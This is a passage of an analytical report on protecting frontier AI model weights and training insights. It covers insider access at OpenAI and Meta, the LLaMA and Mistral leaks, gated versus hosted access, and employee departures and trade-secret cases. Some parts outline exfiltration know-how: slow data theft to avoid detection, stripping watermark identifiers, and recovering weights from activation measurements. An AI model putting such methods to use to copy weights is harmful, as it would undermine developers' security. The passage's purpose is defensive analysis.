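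These accounts are compatible, because the staff were complaining about code and documents, while OpenAI's firmest assurance was about weights. But that assurance describes how OpenAI means its systems to work. If the former researcher who spoke to Gladstone AI was right about the second flaw, any employee could have taken the weights, whatever permissions OpenAI meant them to have.

Shared code can also help a thief reach weights stored elsewhere. It may reveal where the files are and which programs can open them, and programmers sometimes leave passwords in code by mistake. The code is also useful after the theft, because running stolen weights requires the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts that engineers fix before training. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, but reading it in the code is easier.

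The repository's density and complexity may have deterred some attackers in the past. AsiaOne notes that AI agents can now sift through that much material. Employees with access to a huge store of files used to find mostly what they already knew to look for. With an agent, they can ask for everything relevant to a particular training method. A company that still gives its staff the wide access it gave them in 2021 is therefore taking a bigger risk today.

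None of this shows that a habit of publishing was the cause. Google and Meta also built large shared repositories, partly so that engineers could update many connected programs at once. Will DePue, who resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI has since moved engineers to security work, which suggests that the old arrangement was a choice it was able to change.

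### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, concealed with toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The recorder's contents were encrypted. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked for OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorized to take part in them.

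The arrested engineer allegedly used OpenAI's own tools to prepare. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reports that he asked a productivity tool about the company's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of its leaders. According to AsiaOne, a court filing alleges that he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to identify the company officials most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

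Alfozan is charged with eavesdropping, not theft of trade secrets, and has not been convicted. His lawyer told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of such theft (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). Prosecutors replied that the lawyer was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. On 24 November a judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The next day prosecutors asked for him to be returned to custody. The hearing was scheduled for 3 December (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

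Even if prosecutors proved all of this, they would have shown a loss of conversations and documents, since none of these allegations involves model weights. Planting a recorder in a room where he had no business would have exploited poor physical security, which a secretive company can have as easily as an open one. The searches would have used a permission that OpenAI gave its staff to help them work faster, so broad internal access is more plausibly to blame for those. But many companies that publish no research also have shared calendars and room listings.

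A company can reduce the second risk by limiting its search tool to documents the person asking already has permission to read. This does little good if everyone can read nearly everything. Someone then has to go through years of documents and decide who needs which, a much bigger job than adjusting the tool.

### An allegation against Meta

Meta would be a better test of an open-leaning organisation than OpenAI, because it has released the weights of many of its large models. The best-known allegation about its internal access concerns user data. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, sued the company in September 2025, alleging that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, including personal information, and could copy it without leaving an audit trail. Meta rejected his account and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

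If Baig is right, a great many engineers at WhatsApp, one part of Meta, could take sensitive data unnoticed. That would not show that they or Meta's AI researchers could open the weights of a withheld model. WhatsApp's engineers may have had their access because a messaging service with billions of users constantly needs repairs, which has little to do with publishing research. The lawsuit is a reason to ask Meta how it controls access to its models, but it is only weak evidence of how well those models are protected.

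### Twenty people or a thousand

The more people who can read a model's weights, the more likely it is that someone will steal them. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on weights, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that no head of a leading laboratory has fifty employees who could each be trusted with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. The files are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief can use bribery, extortion or an appeal to ideology. Even if a laboratory had fifty such employees and gave them all read access, the chance that none would steal the weights would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, leaving an almost two in three chance of a leak.

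The same method works for a yearly risk. If n people can copy a file, and each has a probability p of losing it in a given year through dishonesty or carelessness, then

chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the table, the individual risks are illustrative, not measured.

| People who can copy the file | Yearly risk per person | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% |
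| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 2% |

Better vetting and training might halve each person's risk, but a thousand people would still be about twenty times as likely to lose the file as the original twenty. To get down to 2% by making people more reliable, the company would have to cut each person's risk by a factor of fifty. Taking read access away from 980 people would usually be easier, especially if, as RAND found, most of them can do their work without it.

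The calculation assumes that everyone counted can copy the file, that they are all equally risky, and that their lapses are independent. Independence is doubtful, because a company that vets badly probably vets everyone badly. Suppose everyone on the staff poses the same risk, which is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, so the average is still 0.1%. With a thousand people, the chance of a loss is about 10% at the lower risk and 85% at the higher, which averages 47% instead of 63%. Access for a thousand people is still far more dangerous than access for twenty, but the 63% figure is not a reliable forecast.

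Requiring two people to approve every copy would help a small group more than a large one. Under the original assumptions, the chance that at least two people go wrong in the same year is about 0.02% in a group of twenty and 26% in a group of a thousand. Two of them would also have to find each other and agree to cooperate.

Some attacks hardly depend on how many people can read the weights. Nevo described the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. Hackers hid a backdoor in a software supplier's updates, which some 18,000 organisations installed. The hackers, whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, went on to attack more than 200 of them. If a laboratory ran a 5% yearly risk of losing its weights through a supplier, cutting the number of readers from 1,000 to 20 would reduce its total risk from about 65% to 7%. Further cuts could never take it below 5%, so the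 laboratory would then do better to examine its software than to remove more readers.

Outsiders cannot do these calculations for a real laboratory unless they know how many people hold each kind of permission. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers tell regulators, in a confidential annex, what access controls they use and how many people have each level of access. The annex would be confidential because published details might help a malicious insider. They acknowledge that some of their proposals go beyond what companies now do, particularly on insider threats. A count of people at each level would be more informative than a statement that a company's culture is open or closed, provided it included everyone who could copy the weights in practice and not just those with formal permission.

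### How long the copying takes

The size of the weight files also helps protect them. RAND noted that by 2024 the weights of leading models took up terabytes. A model with 816 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 816 gigabytes. The table compares this with an hour of speech recorded at 32 kilobits per second and a message of about 3,000 characters describing a training method.

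| What leaves the building | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 816 GB | 1.8 hours | 7.6 days |
| An hour of recorded speech | 14 MB | 0.1 seconds | 12 seconds |
| A message describing a training method | 3 KB | Under a millisecond | A few milliseconds |

The times assume that the thief can use the whole connection at full speed and that nobody interrupts the transfer. Storing each parameter in half a byte, a common way to shrink a model that somewhat reduces its quality, would halve the times for the model, while using two bytes would double them.

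A limit on network speed can stretch a theft from under two hours to a week, which gives security staff time to notice it. The limit does not slow down someone who can reach the machine and plug in a drive. A fast portable drive, writing at 500 megabytes a second, could copy the whole model in 27 minutes. That is one reason to keep weights in a data centre that most employees never enter rather than in the office where they work.

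A patient thief can also avoid sudden large transfers. The SolarWinds hackers had undetected access for an estimated 14 months. In that time, a thief could remove 816 gigabytes at less than 2 gigabytes a day, which is less data than streaming a typical high-definition film uses. A developer therefore has to monitor the total data leaving over months as well as the transfer speed. This is easier if the machines that hold the weights rarely need to send out anything except the model's replies.

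By the time such a slow theft finished, the developer might have a better model. Nevo thinks this matters if the worry is about which country leads in AI, although stolen weights might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It matters less if the model can help someone do something terrible, because the stolen copy stays just as dangerous after the developer has built a better one.

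None of these defences works for the message, because it is about 270 million times smaller than the model and looks like any other message. An employee can also memorise the contents and send nothing.

### Ideas have to reach the people who use them

More people need to know how a model works than need to read its weights. RAND observed in 2024 that researchers have to know a model's architecture to improve it, and engineers have to know it to make the model run efficiently. An engineer who leaves the company can still remember the architecture. RAND gave this as a reason to concentrate on weights, the part a company had a realistic chance of securing.

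Two years later Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect algorithmic insights. This is harder than protecting weights, because a company can gather its weights in one place, but its insights are too scattered among people, messages and hard drives. They counted 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights. The experts they consulted rated both human spying and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker.

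The worry about broad access is therefore largely justified for ideas, since nobody can work on a training method without learning what it is. But an engineer can use weights through a copy-resistant interface without reading them. Broad access threatens weights only where permission to use the model also allows people to copy it, where a flaw lets them copy it, or where code and documents help an attacker find a way in. A developer can close most of those routes while its researchers keep using the model every day.

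Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy for leaks of ideas is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, staff and computer systems so that fewer people know the whole of anything important. Suppose a hundred people know every part of a training method, and each has a 1% yearly chance of giving it away, ten times the figure used above for weights because a careless remark can be enough. The chance that somebody discloses the whole method within a year is about 63%. If only ten people knew everything and the other ninety knew one part each, the chance of a single person giving away the whole method would fall to just under 10%. Partial leaks would be as likely as before, and a rival might piece several together. The remaining risk would come mostly from the ten, who would tend to be senior people with many outside contacts and would be hard to replace on a project.

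Such rules become much more burdensome at higher security levels. At the lower levels of the RAND scheme, most measures are normal good practice. The third level adds formal classification of documents, a programme for detecting insider threats and separate sections of the company's network. The top two levels may require isolated and electronically shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity at those levels to be sharper for insights than for weights, because the restrictions fall on people's daily work instead of on a file in one place. Researchers who took their jobs partly to publish would probably resent those restrictions far more than losing permission to copy a file they seldom need to open.

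## What happens when outsiders are given a restricted model?

Copy-resistant interfaces and limits on network speed protect weights only on machines the developer controls. Outside researchers often want the files themselves, and some developers have agreed to send them, usually through gated access, in which approved applicants receive the weights under terms that forbid passing them on. The best-known public leak of an AI model happened under this kind of arrangement.

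### One week of restricted access

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited applications for access from academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories, and said Meta would decide case by case. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. Meta said it was sharing the models because researchers without full access to large models had struggled to understand how the models work or to reduce their bias and false statements.

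According to The New York Times (2023), Meta's researchers in Paris wanted to release LLaMA as open source, and the legal and policy teams objected that this might give powerful technology to people with bad intentions. But ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and Mark Zuckerberg wanted to get a project out fast. Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests.

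On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the models. People who download a torrent fetch pieces of it from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

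Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who published his own interview with The Verge under the name shawwn (2023), was downloading the files through a torrent that was going to take more than 16 hours. The pieces he already had included a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. It fetched the files straight from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. At that speed, all four models (118 billion parameters, or 236 gigabytes at two bytes each) would have taken about 18 minutes. Presser told other people about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Ninety minutes later he had put a complete copy on a commercial storage service, and he assumes thousands of people downloaded it from there.

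Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the way Meta had released the model. Fortune (2023) reported that the company also said it would not give up its open research practices. On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, Meta asked GitHub to remove Presser's project for downloading the models (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). GitHub applied the request to the original repository and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total. This made the files a little harder to find but did not affect copies that people already had.

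In a letter of 6 June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, given the "seemingly minimal protections" in its release. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own servers instead of sending them the files. But they accepted that having the full model allows kinds of research and testing that are harder with a closed one.

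### The leaker had permission to download

If Presser is right about the link, an approved applicant received the files as Meta intended and then made them public, so nobody had to break into Meta. The leak would have happened even if Meta's internal access controls were excellent. It would therefore be a failure of gated access, and weak evidence about how well Meta guards models it doesn't share with outsiders.

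Presser thought the leaker was not a Meta employee, because the company had been sending links to selected outsiders. He also thought Meta could identify the person by looking up the link in its records. Both guesses are sensible, and Meta's remark about people circumventing the approval process fits the first, but an employee could have obtained a link too. Meta refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge, and nobody seems to have named the leaker publicly since, though Meta may know who it was.

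Openness contributed more directly here than in the cases at OpenAI. The leaker used a permission that Meta had granted to make sharing easy, partly out of what it called a commitment to open science. Competition with OpenAI also played a part, if The New York Times is right about Zuckerberg's hurry. But Meta had decided to share this model quite widely, and a few months later it offered the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak took away Meta's control over who used LLaMA and when, but Meta had never meant to keep the model to itself.

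The leak did the most harm to people who had kept to the terms. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution complained in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news summary, reported that Stanford University researchers held back the weights of Alpaca, a model they had built on top of LLaMA, while they discussed the matter with Meta. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that breaking the terms of a release made in good faith would make companies less willing to share with academics. Meta's view changed little, and Joelle Pineau, its vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that spring that LLaMA's release was gated because a completely open one would not have been responsible.

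### Counting the people who hold a copy

Meta had used the same arrangement the year before for OPT-175B, its imitation of GPT-3, and there is no well-known leak of that model. By July 2022, more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for it, and Meta had approved 668 institutions, about 300 of them universities, in 49 countries (Meta, 2022). Meta prioritised applicants who supplied links to earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Staff checked each form by hand before sending a download link. The licence was non-commercial, and Meta excluded military researchers and anyone working with biometric or surveillance data, as the news summary *GPT-Free* reported.

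The number of recipients may explain part of the difference. Suppose each of LLaMA's 4,000 recipients was equally likely to post the files, and that this likelihood p was just large enough to make the chance of a leak even. Then

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5,

which gives a p of about 1 in 5,800. At the same individual risk, a model with 668 recipients would have an 11% chance of leaking. If Meta had approved all 100,000 requests for LLaMA, a leak would have been practically certain. The 668 were institutions, each of which may have given copies to several people, so the true figure for OPT-175B would be somewhat higher than 11%.

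But models have also leaked from smaller groups. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI gave its text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, to researchers before releasing it to the public. Just over a thousand received it, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* reports that they had to request the weights, which were for academic research only. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which relies on a single news report, says the model appeared on 4chan before its release date and that users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The database dates the incident to 17 August.

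Five days later Stability AI published the weights itself, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) records. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI said the public version had been trained for only a few more steps than the one it gave researchers. The company also added a filter for unwanted images, which users could adjust. The leak therefore gave people a slightly earlier start with a model they were about to get anyway. Whoever posted it may have seen little harm in that, since Stability AI had said from the beginning that a public release would follow soon.

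The French developer Mistral shared a model with only a few customers, and it leaked. In a post on 31 January 2024 that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one customer had leaked the old model. Mistral had trained it quickly from Llama 2 to start working with these customers. Mensch said the company had distributed it "quite openly", but he did not give the terms. The leaked copy spread through 4chan. In most tests by users, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model, according to The Decoder. VentureBeat reported that before Mensch's explanation, some users had suspected Mistral of leaking the model on purpose.

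If a developer shares weights with five companies and each lets 200 employees read the files, a thousand people have access without being vetted by the developer. The developer may still think of itself as having five recipients.

It also matters how much people want a model and how easily they can run it. Stable Diffusion fitted into a few gigabytes and ran on a good home computer. Meta said its second-smallest LLaMA model beat GPT-3 on many tests while running on a single data-centre chip. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), OPT-175B needed 16 older data-centre chips, and anyone could already download versions with up to 30 billion parameters. An anonymous 4chan user would have had little use for the full model. There are too few cases to separate these effects from the stricter screening or from luck.

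### Why a licence cannot recall a copy

A licence binds the person who accepts it. If an approved researcher posted LLaMA, Meta could have sued that person or withdrawn permission to use the model, but neither would have deleted the copies on other people's computers. The people who downloaded the torrent had not agreed to the licence, so Meta relied on copyright against them, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. A notice to GitHub works because GitHub is a company with a legal department, but nobody can send one notice to thousands of private computers.

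Google DeepMind has tried to make leakers of its AlphaFold 3 model easier to trace. The model predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules, and scientists have been able to request its weights since November 2024. The request form, *AlphaFold 3*, is open only to people at non-commercial organisations such as universities. They may not share the weights outside their organisation, use them for commercial work or train a similar model on the predictions. Each applicant's weights file contains a unique identifier, and Google keeps records of who downloaded what and when.

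An identifier can discourage a careful person from posting the file and help the developer find out who leaked it, but it cannot undo a leak. A determined leaker may also be able to remove it. Two recipients can compare their copies to see where the files differ, and compressing a model changes its numbers slightly, which could erase the identifier. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, but he did not say whether that was how the company traced the leak.

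Personal identifiers also tend to increase the number of copies. The University of Hong Kong instructs each of its AlphaFold 3 users to request and keep a personal copy of the weights. The Ohio Supercomputer Center says on its *AlphaFold 3* page that it no longer keeps the weights in a central location because of Google DeepMind's terms. Fifty scientists at one university might then hold fifty copies in separate accounts, when one copy on a professionally run machine could have served them all. Google DeepMind can trace each copy more easily, but there are more copies to keep secure.

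Anyone can download at least one version of AlphaFold 3's parameters. LocalFold, a tool that predicts structures in a web browser, uses a compressed 265-megabyte copy that its developer has put on a public Hugging Face page. The developer warns that downloading the copy means accepting Google DeepMind's terms, but those terms allow people to use the parameters only if they received them directly from Google. On another page, *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, the same account tells users that it will not post AlphaFold 3's own parameters there and that they must request them. The developer does not explain the difference. Google DeepMind may have given permission for the browser version, so it would be wrong to call it a leak, but an applicant whom the company had refused could still download the weights.

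### Lending the model instead

The alternative is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers. If a collaborator breaks the rules, the developer can close the account. The collaborator keeps the answers already received but has no copy of the model to run. The developer can also record what people ask and limit how much output they receive.

| What the developer provides | What a collaborator can study | What a dishonest collaborator can keep |
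|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | How the model behaves and when it refuses | The answers, which can help to train an imitation |
| Further training on the developer's servers | How easily someone could remove the refusals or teach the model a dangerous skill | Answers from the retrained model |
| Experiments on the model's internal workings | How the model reaches an answer | Measurements, which in large amounts can reveal weights |
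| The files | All of these, and anything the developer did not think of | The model |

Hosted access can also go wrong. Anthropic let about 40 companies use Claude Mythos Preview, and in April 2026 it was investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". As with LLaMA, the risk he describes comes from the number of people with access, but an intruder can use a hosted model only until the developer notices, whereas a person with the LLaMA files can use them for ever. Even a short period of use could be serious if the model has dangerous abilities, so a hosted service still needs to limit its users and keep good records.

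### What outside researchers need

Most academic work with a model may not require its weights. In July 2022 Meta listed eleven kinds of research for which people had requested OPT-175B, including answering scientific questions, moderating online platforms and translating languages with few written texts. Most of these look possible with a hosted model, although Meta described each in only a few words. Making predictions from hospital records is a likely exception, since privacy law may stop a hospital from sending patients' data to an outside company's server. That hospital would have to run a model itself, but it could usually use one that is already open.

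AlphaFold 3 is a harder test because Google DeepMind tried hosted access first and scientists rejected it. When the paper was published in May 2024, outsiders could use the model only through a website with limited functions. The company said this balanced research access against the commercial interests of its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which was using the model to look for new drugs. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the published work without the code or weights, according to a *Nature* article quoted by Human Progress. Google DeepMind soon promised to release an open-source version within six months.

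Part of that complaint was about this website. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its code documentation that the website accepts a narrower range of small molecules and chemical modifications than the downloadable program. A less restricted website would have let scientists do more without giving them the weights, but it would not have satisfied someone who wanted to repeat a published result ten years later, after the company had changed the model or closed the website. A developer can promise to keep an old version running, but researchers have to trust the developer to do it.

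Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model reaches its answers. They record its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a text, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. This requires access to the model's internals but not necessarily a copy of the model, because the developer can run the experiment on its own servers and send back the results.

A careless service of this kind could give away the weights. Many of the steps inside a language model have the form

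y = Wx,

where x and y are lists of activations and W is a grid of weights. Anyone who sees x and y for enough different inputs can work out W by solving simultaneous equations. If x contains 8,192 numbers, then 8,192 sufficiently different examples are enough. The model produces one for every token it reads, so a text of about 6,000 words could supply them all. Rounding would leave small errors in the result, and the thief would have to repeat the exercise for every such step, but one text can provide the measurements for all of them at once.

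The developer can prevent this by returning less data. A researcher who wants to know which part of a model stores a fact may need only one score for each part, and the server can calculate those scores. Capping the total data that leaves the server also helps protect large models, as it does against slow theft by an insider. But with a cap of one gigabyte a day, and half a byte per parameter, extracting the largest LLaMA model would take only about a month, and several researchers could do it faster by pooling their allowances. Small models would need a much lower cap, which might hinder legitimate research.

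New methods are harder to use on a restricted model, because the researcher has to run new code on the machines that hold the weights, and the developer must either trust that code or have someone read it first. Reviewing the code takes time and reveals unpublished ideas to a company that may be a competitor. Many researchers could instead develop the method on an open-weight model, then ask the developer to run the finished version on the withheld one.

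Safety testers can also do much of their work through a hosted service. They can look for harmful answers by asking questions. For worst-case tests, the developer can host a version without safety training or let testers train the refusals away on the developer's machines. Meta argued in 2022 that researchers without direct access to large models were limited in designing ways to detect and reduce harm. That was a fair criticism of services that offered only answers, but it is a weaker argument for sending out the model's files if the developer will provide the other kinds of access in the table.

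The more serious difficulty is keeping the tester independent. A developer that hosts the tests can read the questions, cut off a critical tester or quietly supply a better-behaved version of the model. A contract can forbid these things, but the tester may have trouble proving a breach. An auditor who holds the weights avoids this problem but must guard them, probably without a leading laboratory's security staff. Secured rooms for auditors would avoid creating an extra copy of the weights, although whoever runs the room would still have some power over the audit.

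All of this costs the developer more than sending a download link. Engineers must build the service, answer researchers' questions and check their code. The developer must also provide the computing power, which the recipients of OPT-175B supplied themselves. An organisation used to releasing its models may lack the staff and budget for this when it first withholds one, and its usual collaborators will still be asking for the files.

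## What do researchers take when they change jobs?

Employees who leave a laboratory take years of experience in building models with them. Nearly all of this is lawful, and they don't need to ask anyone, whereas an outside researcher has to ask for a model's files. A few departing employees also copy files, which usually breaks a contract and may be a crime.

### How often people leave

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that Anthropic kept 80% of its hires for at least two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%, as Dataconomy reported. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11% leave Anthropic each year and 20% leave Meta.

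These differences have little to do with openness. Meta, which leans open, lost people fastest, but the more closed OpenAI was close behind. Closed development also didn't keep staff from leaving xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than fifty researchers and engineers working on xAI's Grok models left after SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, some because they lost their jobs.

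Newer figures come from Zeki, a British data company that follows 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 Meta hired 3 for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. These ratios depend on growth as well as departures, so they are not retention rates. If a laboratory of 100 people loses 20, it hires one person for each departure if it only replaces them, but six if it also grows to 200. Anthropic's 22 is therefore due in large part to its rapid growth.

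Zeki also recorded that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Together, these three direct competitors hired 60% of those who left.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that DeepMind's losses coincided with stricter publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. Stern's finding that scientists give up pay for the freedom to publish suggests that such rules would drive some people away. But the current and former staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public. Someone who cared mainly about publishing training methods would also have been unlikely to choose Anthropic or OpenAI. If the rules did push people out, they kept some methods unpublished but led people who knew those methods to join competitors.

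The LLaMA paper had fourteen authors, only three of whom were still at Meta by May 2025. Five had gone to Mistral, according to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*. Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent* reports that two of the five, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded the company with Arthur Mensch. Another author, Aurélien Rodriguez, joined the Canadian developer Cohere.

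Mistral's founders did not need to steal anything, because Meta had published the LLaMA paper and the weights were widely available online. In September 2023, about five months after the company's founding, Mistral released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Mistral's own tests. Nobody can say exactly how much of that result came from the founders' experience and how much from the paper. But thousands of other people had the paper and few of them did as well, so the experience probably mattered a lot.

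In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple to staff a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, OODA Loop reports. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automatically compiled and probably incomplete list, records 41 publicly reported moves between leading laboratories from January 2025 to late August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. Thirteen people joined Meta in June 2025 alone, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office.

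A rough calculation shows what this does to a secret method. Suppose ten people at DeepMind know the whole of it. SignalFire's figure implies that each has about a 12% chance of leaving in a given year, and Zeki's that 60% of leavers go to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so each has about a 7% chance of joining one of those three. Then

chance that at least one of the ten does so within a year = 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

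The two figures come from different years and different groups of staff. People who know a whole method may also be paid more to stay, or recruited more heavily, than the average employee. But the chance would be considerable even if the true rate were half as high.

### Two engineers accused of copying files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer. The documents described Google's AI chips and network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District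 of California, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The prosecutors' description of the stolen secrets does not include model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was appealing in October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer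 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Google has a long tradition of publishing AI research, so this is the closest known case to a theft from a publish-by-default culture. But Google treated these designs as secrets, and Ding had an ordinary commercial motive, since he told investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The documents were also far easier to move than a model, because two thousand pages of plain text take up only about 6 megabytes.

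The other engineer, Xuechen Li, joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers, and helped develop and train Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. On the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and on 1 August he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of security logs. The company says Li admitted the copying in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present.

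Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that the accusation covers xAI's "entire code base". xAI lists model weights among its trade secrets but does not mention them in its account of what Li copied, and the weights of a model like Grok would probably not be kept on a work laptop. xAI did not publish by default. It had released the weights of an older Grok model, but it told the court that "utmost secrecy" in developing models was critically important. If xAI's account is right, a fairly closed developer lost its code to an employee whose job already gave him wide access.

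In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li.

xAI then sued OpenAI as well. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI, as Courthouse News reported. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for good on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). That ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and did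 not settle xAI's separate case against Li. The FBI was also investigating him in February 2026, as Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm, noted at the time.

### The last month, and the sense of ownership

In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), Moore, Cappelli and colleagues at CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed 48 cases of employees stealing their employers' intellectual property. Most of the thieves' jobs already gave them access to what they took. They tended to take it within about a month of resigning, often when they planned to start a new job or business.

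CERT distinguished between people who acted alone and people who led a scheme and recruited others. Those who acted alone often felt entitled to the material because they had helped make it. Many had signed agreements that gave ownership to the employer, but these did little to change how they felt.

By xAI's account, Li fits the timing well. Ding fits it only partly, because he began uploading documents about nineteen months before he left. An employer that checked only a leaver's last month of activity would have caught his final download but missed the original theft. The pattern may also partly reflect how employers look for thieves. If they examine people's records mainly when they resign, they will mostly find thefts from around that time.

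A publishing culture could strengthen researchers' sense that they own their work. Their names go on the papers, other scientists credit them rather than the company, and their next employer hires them based on those papers. A researcher who has been told for ten years that results belong to science may find it odd that the company's shareholders own the training code.

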